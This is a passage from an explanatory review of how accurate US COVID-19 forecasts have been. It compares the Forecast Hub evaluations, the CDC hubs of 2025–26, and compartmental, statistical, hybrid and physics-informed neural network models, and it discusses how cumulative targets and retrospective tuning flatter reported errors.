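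Most models' coverage hardly changed between one and four weeks, so the coverage in the table is a fair guide to month-ahead forecasts of deaths. But in the individual waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, coverage was lower and forecasts lagged further behind the trend at four weeks. The Hub ensemble's worst four-week result came in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better.

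Few models did well consistently. Cramer and colleagues divided the pandemic into four phases, and only MechBayes and the Hub ensemble ranked in the top three in three of them. Every model had the best score for at least one combination of state, week and horizon. The ensemble had the best score least often, but it ranked in the top half of models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts.

Colonna and colleagues were more critical of death forecasts. They scored only four-week-ahead forecasts for 49 states in 2021 and found that most of the 22 individual models performed worse than the baseline. By their test, 16 of the 22 were not calibrated in the median state. That number is probably too high because the test treats overlapping weeks as independent.

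The two studies also score forecasts differently. Colonna and colleagues multiplied a calibration score by a sharpness score, with calibration dominating the result, while the WIS penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly. A model with good medians but overly narrow intervals can therefore beat the baseline on the WIS and lose to it on Colonna and colleagues' score. Their measure of central accuracy also favours a flat forecast like the baseline's. It averages the ratio of reported to predicted deaths over the year, so the baseline's underestimates when deaths are rising offset its overestimates when they are falling.

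In their results, the ratio of reported to predicted deaths had a typical spread of a factor of 1.93 or less for half of the models. If a model with a spread of 1.93 predicted 100 deaths and had no overall bias, about two-thirds of the outcomes would lie between roughly 50 and 190. Month-ahead forecasts of deaths were therefore often useful for distinguishing a bad month from a mild one, but less useful for ordering supplies.

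### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Case reports gave forecasters of deaths an early signal that forecasters of cases lacked. Lopez and colleagues point out that hospital forecasts in France, which also did well, generally used case reports too. Some teams looked for a similar signal for cases in internet searches, medical claims and online surveys, but these improved forecasts only modestly. Studies of wastewater gave mixed results.

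The delay between infection and death also reduces the effect of any change in transmission after the forecast date. This helps to explain why MechBayes's intervals had 93% coverage for deaths even though they didn't account for such changes. The same omission would have lowered coverage much more for cases.

The evaluation of death forecasts also covered a slightly easier period, ending in October 2021, before Omicron, while the evaluation of case forecasts included the start of that wave. This can explain only part of the gap, because case forecasts had already failed during the winter and Delta waves, which both evaluations cover.

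Forecasts of deaths are useful for fewer purposes, however. Deaths rise weeks after the infections that cause them, and a health department that wants to slow transmission needs to know sooner. The forecasts that would have been most useful for slowing transmission were the least reliable.

### Model type, team and data

These evaluations show how well particular teams forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about compartmental models as a class. Models built on some form of the SEIR equations had relative WIS values from 0.63 to 1.37 for deaths, so a team's use of those equations is a poor guide to how accurate its forecasts were.

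Each submission combined a set of equations with a choice of data, a fitting method, a rule for making intervals and much human work. The MechBayes team corrected reporting errors by hand, and the Columbia team chose a scenario each week. The LNQ-ens1 team weighted its three component models by hand, based on the previous week's results. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1's success came from a component model, a data source, the weighting or something else. Some teams also changed their models during the pandemic, so a single name in the archive can cover several methods.

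Extra data do not explain the differences in accuracy between models. Of the seven individual models of deaths with a relative WIS of 0.75 or lower, four used data beyond reports of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, such as demographic or mobility data. Cramer and colleagues note that the most accurate models included some that represent transmission and some that mostly extrapolate trends.

The model labels are also uncertain, because Chharia and colleagues assigned them partly from keywords in the models' names. They classed MOBS-GLEAM_COVID and JHUAPL-Bucky as hybrids, although both divide the population into compartments, and they put Karlen-pypm under "other". They classed USC-SI_kJalpha as an ensemble but listed its method as SIR. Reclassifying a few such models could change a group's average considerably.

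A team could isolate the effect of the equations only by changing the model while keeping the data, fitting method and forecast dates the same. The Hub did not collect such experiments, because its purpose was to provide forecasts during an emergency. Cramer and colleagues warn that any attempt to estimate this effect from the Hub's archive would confuse the effects of a model's features with those of other differences in how teams built and checked their models.

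### US COVID-19 forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The CDC's current hub began by collecting forecasts of hospital admissions. Since June 2025 it has also accepted forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, and the CDC added these to its public forecasts in February 2026. The agency prefers to forecast admissions rather than deaths because deaths have become rarer and because hospitals can respond to a predicted surge by adding staff or delaying planned operations.

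Teams forecast the current week and the next three. They use either statistical models or transmission models, which may be compartmental or simulate individuals. The CDC's ensemble forecast is the median of the submissions. In mid-October 2026, 12 groups forecast admissions and three forecast emergency visits, far fewer than the average of 41 models a week that forecast deaths in 2021. The CDC web page showed forecasts only to October 31, three weeks after the last week of data.

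For the week ending October 24, the ensemble's median forecast was that COVID-19 would account for 0.4% of emergency visits, with a 95% interval from 0.25% to 0.66%. The latest reported figure was 0.44%. Admissions data are still incomplete, and the CDC warned that this could affect the forecasts. In 31 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the most recent week.

Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University (unrelated to the MIT model of the same name), scored the forecasts of COVID-19 admissions made between November 2024 and May 2025. The ensemble had the best average WIS, at 35.2 admissions. UMass-ar6_pooled was second, at 37.8. It appears to be an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from recent ones. Delphi's own submission scored 44.8. The gap between the first two may be due to chance, because scores vary widely from week to week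 and state to state.

The 95% intervals were still generally too narrow, though more teams came within ten percentage points of 95% coverage than for influenza. The season was also fairly easy to forecast, since many states had only a weak winter wave and some had none. Good scores in such a season are little evidence that the same models would forecast another wave like Omicron well.

The CDC also publishes an outlook for each respiratory season, which covers months instead of weeks. For 2025–26, it expected the combined peak in hospitalizations for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to be within 20% of the previous season's, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. It expected a higher peak for COVID-19 if a new variant emerged. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reported that the combined peak was within the expected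 range, but that the individual diseases had not followed the course the agency's experts expected.

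## Tests of single compartmental models

Many teams tested their own models and published the results. Their headline errors are often between 4% and 16%, whereas the typical case forecast in the Forecast Hub was off by about 50% four weeks ahead. Much of the gap arises because several papers scored cumulative totals, some tested forecasts only two weeks ahead, and one averaged errors in a way that let overestimates and underestimates cancel.

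### How cumulative totals hide errors

A forecast error looks smaller on a cumulative count, and for a team that starts from the correct total, a simple rule gives the size of the effect:

error in the total = error in new cases × (new cases ÷ final total)

If a region has had 1,000,000 cases and a model forecasts 100,000 more in the next month when 200,000 occur, the forecast is 50% too low for new cases but only 8% too low for total cases. With 200,000 past cases, the same miss would make the total 25% too low. Percentage errors in total cases therefore can't be compared across stages of an epidemic, and a model can seem to improve over time just because the total keeps growing.

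*A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19 in the USA* reports errors for one system that made daily forecasts for the following four weeks. During real-time use, its national error stayed below 8% for new deaths and 2% for cumulative deaths in the US, and below 29% and 10% in Japan.

The effect is much larger in *A multi-method approach to modeling COVID-19 disease dynamics in the United States*, where Mokhtari, Mineo and colleagues (2021) tested a model on the 20 most populous US states. Their model has an SEIR-type system for each of five age groups in every county, and assumes that the reproduction number R continues its trend of the past two weeks. They fitted it to cumulative cases from March 15 to October 31, 2020, and forecast the totals for three dates in November. The forecasts were too low for every state on every date, by an average of 6.7% after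 two weeks, 11.6% after three and 16.2% after four. The four-week errors ranged from 7.1% in California to 32.4% in Michigan.

Subtracting the totals for November 14 from those for November 28 gives the new cases in the third and fourth weeks, where the errors are far larger:

| Place | Error in total cases on November 28 | Error in new cases, November 15–28 |
|---|---|---|
| California | −7% | −45% |
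| Florida | −8% | −50% |
| Tennessee | −9% | −34% |
| New York | −9% | −63% |
| Washington | −22% | −78% |
| Michigan | −32% | −69% |
| All 20 states combined | −14% | −57% |

The model predicted about 660,000 new cases for the 20 states in those two weeks, but health departments reported 1.53 million. The model's error in the total was smallest for California, but it still missed almost half of the state's new cases.

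Mokhtari and colleagues also give a range for each forecast, based on the 95% confidence interval for R. On November 28, the reported total was inside the range in seven states and above it in the other 13.

The death forecasts, by contrast, were too high. Forecasts of cumulative deaths were an average of 3.2% too high after two weeks and 3.8% after four, but the combined forecast of new deaths in the last two weeks was about 26% too high. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest that inconsistent recording of cases and causes of death may have contributed. The model also counts any patient who needs an intensive care bed as a death once the county's beds are full, which may have added to the error.

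All 20 forecasts started on the same day, just before a steep rise across much of the country, so they are little more than one test. They are good evidence that this model missed the start of the winter wave, but they don't show how it would have done in a quieter month.

DELPHI is an SEIR-type model with 11 compartments from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *From predictions to prescriptions*, Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020) fitted it separately to each state's data up to April 27, 2020, and forecast cases and deaths for April 28 to May 12. The median state had an average error of 8.5% for cases and 7.8% for deaths. In the worst tenth of states, the errors were above 16.7% for cases and 25.1% for deaths.

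This test covers about two weeks, not a month, and its targets appear to be cumulative. If a state's total grew by a third during the test, an 8.5% error in the total on the last day would be a 34% error in the number of new cases over the test period.

A longer DELPHI forecast is more impressive. In early April, when the United States had reported 200,000 to 300,000 cases, the model projected 1.2 to 1.4 million by mid-May, and the count about 40 days later agreed. Roughly four-fifths of that total was new, so the cumulative target hid little. But this was a single national forecast, made in conditions that suited the model. DELPHI multiplies the transmission rate by

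γ(t) = (2/π) × arctan(−(t − t₀)/k) + 1

where t₀ sets the timing of the government's response and k how gradually it takes effect. (This γ is not the recovery rate of the SIR model.) The multiplier starts near 2 and falls towards 0, so transmission can only decline. That was a reasonable description of a spring of lockdowns, but this version of the model could not have predicted a rise in transmission when states reopened. DELPHI's later death forecasts for the Hub were only about 1% better than the baseline.

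*Identification of a time-varying SIR Model for Covid-19* (Haselein and Eckhard, 2024) reports the smallest 30-day error, an average of 3.95% with a standard deviation of 12.48%. Haselein and Eckhard fitted an SIR model with a different transmission rate for each day to 770 days of data from the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. On each day from day 100 onward, they forecast cumulative cases by holding the latest transmission rate constant.

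The average error is small partly because forecasts that were too high cancelled out forecasts that were too low. Combining the average and the standard deviation gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 13% of the total. If a fifth of the total was new that month, an error of that size would equal about 65% of the new cases.

The forecasts were probably too high overall. The paper's formula subtracts the forecast from the reported total, so no error could exceed 100%, yet the average error at 180 days is 123%. The calculation must have either reversed the subtraction or ignored the sign. A reversed subtraction is more likely because the short-range errors are spread around zero. Haselein and Eckhard advise against using the model more than 14 days ahead.

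### Tests on weekly counts and reconstructed infections

O'Dea and Drake (2022) put their model, GISST, through a harder test in *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters*. They forecast California's weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead and its daily hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. The forecasts were dated from June 29, 2020, to April 26, 2021, and each used only the data available on its date. The study used the WIS to score these forecasts alongside those of the Hub's baseline and ensemble.

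GISST is an SEIR-type model with random variation in each step. Its transmission rate depends on how much time people spend at home (from Google's mobility data), the number of vaccine doses given, and a component that can drift from week to week. For the forecast, O'Dea and Drake assumed that the transmission rate moves back towards the recovery rate, the level at which R is about 1 when few people are immune, instead of staying constant. With the coefficient they estimated in April 2021, the gap between the two rates shrinks by 6% a day, so half of it disappears in 11 days and about 82% in 28 days. An R of 1.5 would fall to about 1.09 after four weeks.

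This assumption is plausible because governments and the public tend to tighten precautions when cases rise and relax them when cases fall. It also gave better forecasts than assuming a constant rate, mainly because the model overshot the peaks less.

GISST had a better average WIS than the baseline for both cases and deaths at all four horizons, and its scores were usually closer to the ensemble's than to the baseline's. For hospital admissions, it beat the ensemble at all 28 horizons. Its worst forecasts came in December 2020, when it greatly overpredicted cases and admissions. In its December 14 forecast, even the 0.025 quantile for admissions rose far above the highest number hospitals later reported. The intervals did not account for uncertainty about future transmission, which O'Dea and Drake suggest adding.

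These are the best results for weekly cases in any of the single-model tests here. But they cover only one state, and the months around the winter peak dominate the average scores because case counts were highest then.

*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) models how the public reacts to an epidemic as well as how the disease spreads. A fraction x of people take precautions, which reduces the transmission rate to β₀(1 − x), where β₀ varies with the season. This fraction changes over time according to the costs and benefits of taking precautions, and the benefits increase with the number of infections. The team estimated these costs and benefits using data from the first year of the pandemic in Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona.

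One test compared a seasonal SEIR model with and without a behavioural part, after fitting to 120 days of data. In Texas, California and Arizona, adding behaviour reduced the median error by 34% to 56% over 60 days and by 31% to 50% over 90 days. In Texas, the 60-day error fell from 148 to 98 infected people per 100,000. Colorado's error hardly changed over 60 days and was slightly higher over 90. The model with behaviour also missed the timing and size of California's second peak.

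The paper gives no separate error for the first four weeks, so it provides little direct evidence about month-ahead accuracy. The forecast target was infections rather than reported cases, and the team reconstructed infections from hospital data by assuming that 7% of infected people are in hospital nine days later. The comparison model was easy to beat in three of the four states, because it predicted a rapid decline where infections rose again. A flat forecast would have been a useful second comparison.

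### Bias in the forecasts for Austin

Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested whether real-time forecasts by the University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium, which informed policy in Austin, consistently erred in one direction. They used 246 sets of forecasts for the Austin–Round Rock metropolitan area, dated from August 2020 to April 2022. They tested forecasts of hospitalizations, intensive care patients and deaths from 1 to 20 days ahead, but not forecasts of cases.

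The median forecast was too high for hospitalizations and intensive care patients, particularly at longer horizons, and the bias was weaker for deaths. Sudhakar and colleagues labelled each date as rising or falling, based on the average daily percentage change over the previous 14 days, and regressed the forecast errors on this label. For all three targets, errors were more positive on rising dates, most clearly at horizons of 10 and 20 days. In one regression for hospitalizations, the average error was 126 higher on rising dates than on falling ones. The label depends only on past data, so the forecasters could in principle have used it to correct their forecasts.

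The 246 forecasts are weaker statistical evidence than their number suggests. They were made about every two and a half days and each covered 20 days, so successive forecasts covered mostly the same days. The study period contains only about 30 separate 20-day periods and a handful of surges, but an ordinary regression treats all the forecasts as independent.

Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the bias to features of compartmental models, such as the assumption that everyone mixes equally, and extend this conclusion to every model built on differential equations. Their data support neither claim, because they studied only one model and did not test whether changing those features would remove the bias. Other compartmental models erred in the opposite direction. The 20-state model predicted far too few cases in November 2020, and the Hub's case forecasts were generally too low while cases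 were rising. Part of the error in the Austin forecasts may also have come from the city's response to them. If a predicted surge led the city to tighten restrictions, fewer people would have been hospitalized than the model predicted.

The Texas team does not appear to have published a reply to the 2024 study, which examined the direction of the model's errors. The team had already evaluated its three-week-ahead healthcare forecasts in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, a commentary on that paper, called the evaluation "careful and honest" and noted that it identified places where the model was less accurate than the team wanted.

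### A forecast four months ahead

*A predictive model for Covid-19 spread applied to eight US states* (Khan, Van Bussel and Hussain, 2020) used data up to June 29, 2020, to forecast 8,346,433 confirmed cases and 633,562 deaths in the United States by November 1, about 18 weeks later. Official counts on that date were about 9.2 million cases and 231,000 deaths.

The forecast for total cases was 9% too low, and the forecast for new cases after June 29 was about 13% too low, an excellent result for a forecast this far ahead. But the forecast for total deaths was 2.7 times the official count. Excluding the 125,318 people who had died by June 29, the model predicted about 508,000 deaths, almost five times the roughly 106,000 recorded. Undercounting of deaths cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size.

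The model implied that about 87 of every 1,000 newly confirmed cases would end in death. The actual figure was 50 up to June 29 and about 16 over the forecast period. Khan and colleagues had estimated the death rate from data up to May 9 and kept it fixed, updating only the effect of reopening. By the forecast period, wider testing was finding more mild cases, which lowers the share of confirmed cases that end in death. This probably explains part of the error, but not why the implied rate was higher than the rate in the spring.

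The accurate case forecast is also weak evidence that the model described the epidemic correctly. The model put total infections by November 1, including undetected ones, at 11.3 million, which would mean about 74% had been confirmed. The later estimate for US states discussed above was that only 22.4% of infections had been reported by the end of 2020. The model's fit to past data did not reveal either problem. R² (the share of the variation in the data that the model accounts for) was at least 0.96 for every state, but cumulative counts rise so smoothly that many different models can fit them closely.

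### Why authors' own tests tend to look better

A retrospective test can be as demanding as a real-time one if the team hides all later data and fixes every choice in advance. In practice, however, knowing the outcome can affect the data, the period chosen for the test and the model's settings.

Revised data are the easiest of these to deal with. A forecaster in December 2020 saw the first version of each count, while a researcher a year later usually downloads the corrected one. O'Dea and Drake used archived versions instead, and found that revisions made their California forecasts less accurate, but not catastrophically. As a partial precaution, Hossain and Alam averaged each day's count only with those of earlier days, but they took the counts from a series compiled later.

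A forecast can also use later data in less obvious ways. Hong and colleagues infer each day's infections from hospital data recorded nine days later, which a forecaster would not yet have had. Their 60-day forecast therefore extends only 51 days past the last hospital data used.

The 20-state study may also have tested forecasts on data used to fit the model. It examined whether fitting the model to local data improves forecasts for three places in Virginia. In Richmond, the four-week error in cumulative cases fell from 11.3% to 6.9% with local fitting. But the state totals that Mokhtari and colleagues list as the data for fitting, 223,568 cases and 3,973 deaths, are the counts for November 28, the last day of the forecast.

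The choice of test period can matter more. DELPHI's two-week test took place in a spring when states had lockdowns in place, and a test starting just before the summer wave would probably have gone worse. The authors may not have chosen the period deliberately, since they wrote the paper in mid-2020. But teams with poor results also have less reason to publish them. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models that include behaviour, in which 68% of studies fitted their model to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened. The 20-state study is an exception because it reported large errors from a difficult month.

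Tuning is the hardest to detect, because a paper may report only the final version of a model. O'Dea and Drake openly report that they used trial and error to choose how quickly the parameters could drift, and changed the model's structure until it met their standards for fit. They noticed that forecasts could go wrong when the mobility data ended on a holiday, so they added a rule for holidays. A team working in real time would have learned this only after publishing some bad forecasts. O'Dea and Drake write that good forecasts are less impressive when made after the data are available.

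Hong and colleagues set the seasonal peak in transmission at December 20 for Colorado, January 10 for California and February 20 for Texas and Arizona. They justified the dates by climate, but nobody in the summer of 2020 knew when the winter wave would peak.

Picking the best of many model versions improves a test score even when no version is better than the others. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that are equally accurate in the long run, and their scores in one test vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 10%. The best version will appear about 19% better than average, and this advantage will disappear in the next wave. Versions of the same model usually make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller. A team can avoid this bias by choosing every setting on one wave and scoring the model only on the next.

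## Compartmental models against statistical and machine-learning forecasts

A compartmental model uses information that case counts do not contain, such as how long people stay infectious and that recovered people are mostly immune. A statistical or machine-learning model has to learn everything from past data. The additional information should help, especially near a peak, because a compartmental model can predict that a wave will slow as fewer people remain susceptible.

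Over a few weeks, however, the recent trend often holds most of the usable information. While few people are immune, the SIR model reduces to exponential growth at a rate of γ × (R − 1). Forecasters can estimate that rate from case reports, but not γ and R separately. If cases grow by 4% a day, a team that assumes a five-day infectious period gets an R of 1.2, and a team that assumes ten days gets 1.4. Both teams forecast that daily cases will triple in four weeks, as does an analyst who extends a straight line through the logarithms of the counts.

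The SIR and exponential forecasts diverge once infections use up enough susceptible people. In the earlier example of a state with an R of 1.2 and 500 reported cases per 100,000 people a week, the SIR forecast for four weeks ahead is about 25% below the exponential one if the state detects half of its infections, and more than 50% below if it detects a fifth. With half detected but only 50 reported cases per 100,000 a week, the gap is about 3%. So the SIR equations change the forecast most in a large wave, when the size of the change depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody knows well.

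A compartmental model can represent the delay between infection and death, but a regression can estimate that delay from past cases and deaths. Neither kind of model accounts for how people will behave next month unless the forecaster adds an assumption about it.

### Renewal models and time-series models in six states

Banholzer and colleagues compared the two approaches on reported cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. Their mechanistic models use the renewal equation, which calculates new infections from earlier ones without tracking compartments.

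The two kinds of equation are closely related. Srivastava (2022), in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, proves that the SIR model is a special case of a renewal-type model. In daily steps, a person infected τ days ago is still infectious with probability (1 − γ)^τ. Adding up everyone who is still infectious and putting the total into the SIR term βSI/N gives

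new infections today = (S/N) × sum over τ of [β(1 − γ)^τ × new infections τ days ago]

If everyone else is susceptible, with β at 0.3 and γ at 0.2, each infected person causes 0.3 infections on the first day, 0.24 on the second, 0.192 on the third and so on. These add up to 1.5, which is R0. Other weights can represent other diseases, including those with a delay before people become infectious.

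The six-state study did not test any compartmental models. Renewal models are a fair substitute for the transmission part of an ODE model, but a weaker one when immunity builds up quickly. EpiEstim, one of the study's two renewal models, estimates R from the last seven days and holds it constant, so its forecasts do not slow as people become immune. That matters little over two weeks in most conditions but could matter over four weeks in a large wave.

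The team made a two-week forecast every Sunday for 51 weeks, from March 2020 to March 2021, using the previous 56 days of data. Besides EpiEstim, they ran EpiNow2, a renewal model that adds reporting delays and weekday effects. They compared these with three statistical models: SARIMA, which predicts each day's change from a week earlier; Prophet, which fits a trend made of straight segments; and a Gaussian process, which treats counts on nearby days as more closely related than counts on distant days.

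They scored the logarithm of weekly cases with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates from a limited number of intervals. They also tested how well the models predicted "hotspots", meaning weekly increases of at least 25%, in weeks when cases were not very low.

| Model | Type | CRPS rank | Prediction intervals | Rank for predicting hotspots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
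| Gaussian process | Time series | Best | Good coverage, slightly too wide | Second |
| SARIMA | Time series | Middle | Too narrow | Third |
| EpiEstim | Renewal | Middle | Too narrow | Below all three time-series models |
| EpiNow2 | Renewal | Middle | Good coverage, but very wide at two weeks | Below all three time-series models |
| Prophet | Time series | Worst | Too narrow | Best |

The Gaussian process had the best score in all six states, although its lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim in two-week-ahead forecasts was not statistically significant. It did particularly well when cases were falling because it predicted peaks sooner, which is the task at which a transmission model should excel. It may have done so because its forecasts drift back towards an average level as they get further from the data. O'Dea and Drake got better forecasts in California by similarly letting the transmission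 rate drift back towards the recovery rate.

Prophet had the worst average score but was the best at ranking weeks by their risk of a sharp rise, so a health department might prefer it for early warnings but another model for planning supplies.

Calibration did not depend on whether a model represented transmission. EpiEstim, which assumes Poisson noise, produced intervals that were too narrow, while EpiNow2, which assumes negative binomial noise, had good coverage. The two models also differ in other ways, but their results fit the earlier evidence that assuming Poisson noise makes intervals overconfident.

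The study provides no evidence that renewal equations improve case forecasts up to two weeks ahead. However, it used revised data and did not test forecasts for the third and fourth weeks. It also covered only the first year, so it is weaker evidence about the Delta and Omicron waves.

### Letting a learned component set the transmission rate

Hybrid models keep the compartmental equations but use a statistical or machine-learning method to supply some of their parts. *AutoODE* (Wang, Maddix and colleagues, 2020) used SEIR-type equations that include unreported infections. Its transmission rate followed a line with several bends, and infection could pass between neighbouring states. It fitted the bends, slopes and other coefficients together to recent data, using the same kind of optimization that trains neural networks.

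AutoODE, SuEIR and six neural networks were used to forecast the numbers of infected, removed and dead people in each state for the next seven days, in three separate weeks between July and September 2020. AutoODE's equations were based on SuEIR, a compartmental model. Its average error was 36.5% lower than SuEIR's and 57.4% lower than that of the best neural network.

Most of AutoODE's lead over the neural networks came from the July week, when cases were rising steeply in many states. Its average error for infected people that week was 818, against 4,155 for the best network and 1,746 for SuEIR. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks had little training data and that cases had moved outside the range of that data. Compartmental equations have an advantage here because the relation between infectious people and new infections still applies at levels never seen before. In the August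 and September weeks, AutoODE's total error across the three targets was only about 15% lower than the best network's.

For deaths, at least one neural network beat AutoODE in each of the three forecast weeks. The test also used running totals, and its results include no interval coverage. Three weeks are too few to establish which method is better in general.

The November 2026 study by Hossain and Alam is a cleaner test of what the equations contribute, because two of its methods use the same neural-network design. One forecasts cases directly from the last seven days. The other reconstructs the daily transmission rate from case reports, forecasts that rate and puts it into an SIR model. Hossain and Alam also test a simple regression for forecasting the transmission rate, an SIR model with a constant rate, and ARIMA.

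Its main subject is a "fractional-order" SIR model. In an ordinary SIR model, the rate of change depends only on how many people are in each compartment now. A fractional model also takes past values into account, and a number α sets how much they matter. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary model, and lower values give the past more weight. With a removal rate of 1/14 per day and α at 0.9, an error in the starting number of infectious people still has 0.9% of its original effect after 332 days, compared with practically none in the ordinary model.

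Hossain and Alam chose α using 2020 data and then made forecasts on 27 dates between April and October 2021, for up to 7 and 14 days ahead. The table gives average percentage errors for the seven-day average of reported cases:

| Method | US, 7 days | US, 14 days | Bangladesh, 7 days | Bangladesh, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, constant transmission rate | 11.7% | 19.3% | 22.5% | 35.9% |
| SIR, rate forecast by regression | 9.2% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 22.3% |
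| SIR, rate forecast by neural networks | 9.8% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 32.8% |
| Neural networks on cases alone | 22.1% | 26.7% | 14.5% | 31.6% |
| ARIMA | 9.1% | 15.9% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| Fractional SIR with regression (α = 0.3 in the US, 0.9 in Bangladesh) | 7.5% | 14.6% | 11.1% | 24.6% |

Adding the SIR equations to the neural networks more than halved the seven-day error in the United States. In Bangladesh, it reduced the error only slightly at seven days and not at all at 14. Forecasting the transmission rate by regression gave lower errors in all four columns than holding it constant, as many of the compartmental forecasts described earlier did.

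ARIMA, which does not model infection, did about as well as the best SIR-based methods. None of the differences between it and the main SIR-based forecast was statistically significant. Adding memory reduced the regression method's errors in the United States, though not significantly, and increased them in Bangladesh, where the 2020 data had favoured the ordinary model.

These percentages also make all the methods look more accurate than they are. The seven-day average for tomorrow includes six daily counts that are already known, so only one-seventh of it is a forecast. For the total of the next seven days, which includes no known counts, the US error was 16.1% for the ordinary SIR model with regression and 17.3% with a constant transmission rate. Repeating the previous week's total gave an error of 18.9%. In Bangladesh, the corresponding errors were 23.1%, 35.9% and 34.6%, so the constant-rate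 SIR model did slightly worse than repeating the previous week's total. The study produced no prediction intervals, so their coverage can't be assessed.

### A neural network trained to obey the equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns from data and from differential equations at the same time. Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

total penalty = misfit to the training data + α × violation of the equations

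Here α sets how strictly the network must follow the equations. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against direct simulation of the same epidemic model, an SEIR system with deaths and 16 age groups. The team trained the network once on simulated epidemics, then used it as a fast substitute for solving the equations. For each forecast, they estimated R0 and, for real data, the delay in reporting deaths.

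The simulation and the network both forecast one to four weeks ahead, first for two artificial epidemics generated by the same equations. Averaged over all horizons, the simulation's WIS was lower than the flat baseline's by 81% in the slower epidemic and 91% in the faster one, and the network's was lower by 78% and 87%. But the network's 90% intervals contained only 55% of the counts in the slower epidemic and 32% in the faster one, while the simulation's contained all of them. The simulation includes chance in who gets infected, whereas the network's intervals reflect only uncertainty about R0.

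The team then forecast weekly deaths in London during the first wave, from March to July 2020. Both methods now did far worse than the baseline:

| London weekly deaths | Neural network | Simulation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS relative to baseline, one week ahead | 1.93 | 2.11 | 1 |
| WIS relative to baseline, four weeks ahead | 3.25 | 5.02 | 1 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, one week ahead | 50% | 50% | 83% |
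| Coverage of 90% intervals, four weeks ahead | 33% | 40% | 80% |

Around the peak, forecasts three and four weeks ahead were about four to seven times too high. This is because, in both methods, each forecast assumes a single R0 of at least 1.3 for the whole epidemic, with no allowance for lockdown or other changes in behaviour. Infections can then fall only when enough people have become immune. By July 2020, both methods estimated R0 at about 1.6 and the current R at about 0.7. In these equations, those values mean that more than half of London's population was no longer susceptible, which is implausible for that summer.

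Rama and colleagues deliberately kept the model simple to compare the two methods on equal terms. Their London result is strong evidence against forecasting a real wave with a fixed transmission rate, but much weaker evidence against models such as MechBayes that let the rate change. Comparing it with their results on artificial epidemics shows how much correct equations can improve a forecast and how much a wrong assumption about transmission can harm it.

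The network's lead in London may not come from the network itself. The team suggests that the network may be more flexible than the simulation, but they trained it to reproduce the same equations, and the two methods fit R0 differently. Fitting only the last five weeks of data raised the network's overall coverage from 39% to 62% but hardly helped the simulation. The comparison includes only 15 forecasts at the four-week horizon, all from one wave, so the ranking could easily change elsewhere.

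### Early IHME forecasts of deaths

The best-known failure of an early COVID-19 model in the United States involved a statistical model, not a compartmental one. In March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of daily deaths for each state, which the White House cited at press conferences. The first version fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, without representing susceptible or infectious people or a transmission rate. Because the curve was symmetric, forecast deaths always fell as fast as they had risen, regardless of how the virus was spreading.

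*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared these forecasts with the deaths later reported. For March 30, 2020, only 27% of states had a death count inside the 95% interval published the day before. The count was below the interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%. The next day, it was below in 16% and above in 51%. This reversal suggests that the intervals allowed too little for noise in daily reports.

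IHME revised the model several times in April, and one-day coverage rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that the increase came from much wider intervals and that the central forecasts had not improved.

In early May, IHME added an SEIR component. In the first release after that change, one-day coverage fell to 45%, and most of the misses were forecasts that were too high. The March failure came before the change, so it is not evidence against compartmental models, but replacing a curve with transmission equations did not fix the calibration. These tests covered forecasts at most four days ahead, so they provide little evidence about month-ahead accuracy.

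### Simple and data-driven forecasts of deaths

A much simpler extrapolation than IHME's curve did surprisingly well. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2021), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, took the latest weekly number of US deaths and added the recent weekly change once for each week ahead:

forecast for week k = latest count + k × (latest smoothed count − previous smoothed count)

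If deaths were 7,000 last week and the smoothed series rose by 500, the forecast adds 500 each week, giving 7,500 for next week and 9,000 for the fourth week. This method was compared with the Hub's ensemble between June 2020 and June 2021.

One week ahead, the extrapolation was closer than the ensemble to the reported number in about 61% of weeks. Its errors over the year added up to 49,925 deaths, against 52,885 for the ensemble. Repeating the latest count also gave a slightly smaller total error than the ensemble, at 52,660. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's errors added up to 87,717, about 35% less than the extrapolation's. The comparison used only central forecasts, and it does not isolate the effect of transmission equations because the ensemble combined several kinds of model.

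In *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States*, Ma and Yang (2021) used a more elaborate statistical method, ARGOX. It predicts deaths from recent deaths, cases reported one to four weeks earlier and Google searches for 23 terms such as "loss of taste". Its regression shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors, often to zero. For states, they also used data from nearby areas and chose among three versions of the method based on each version's errors over the previous 15 weeks.

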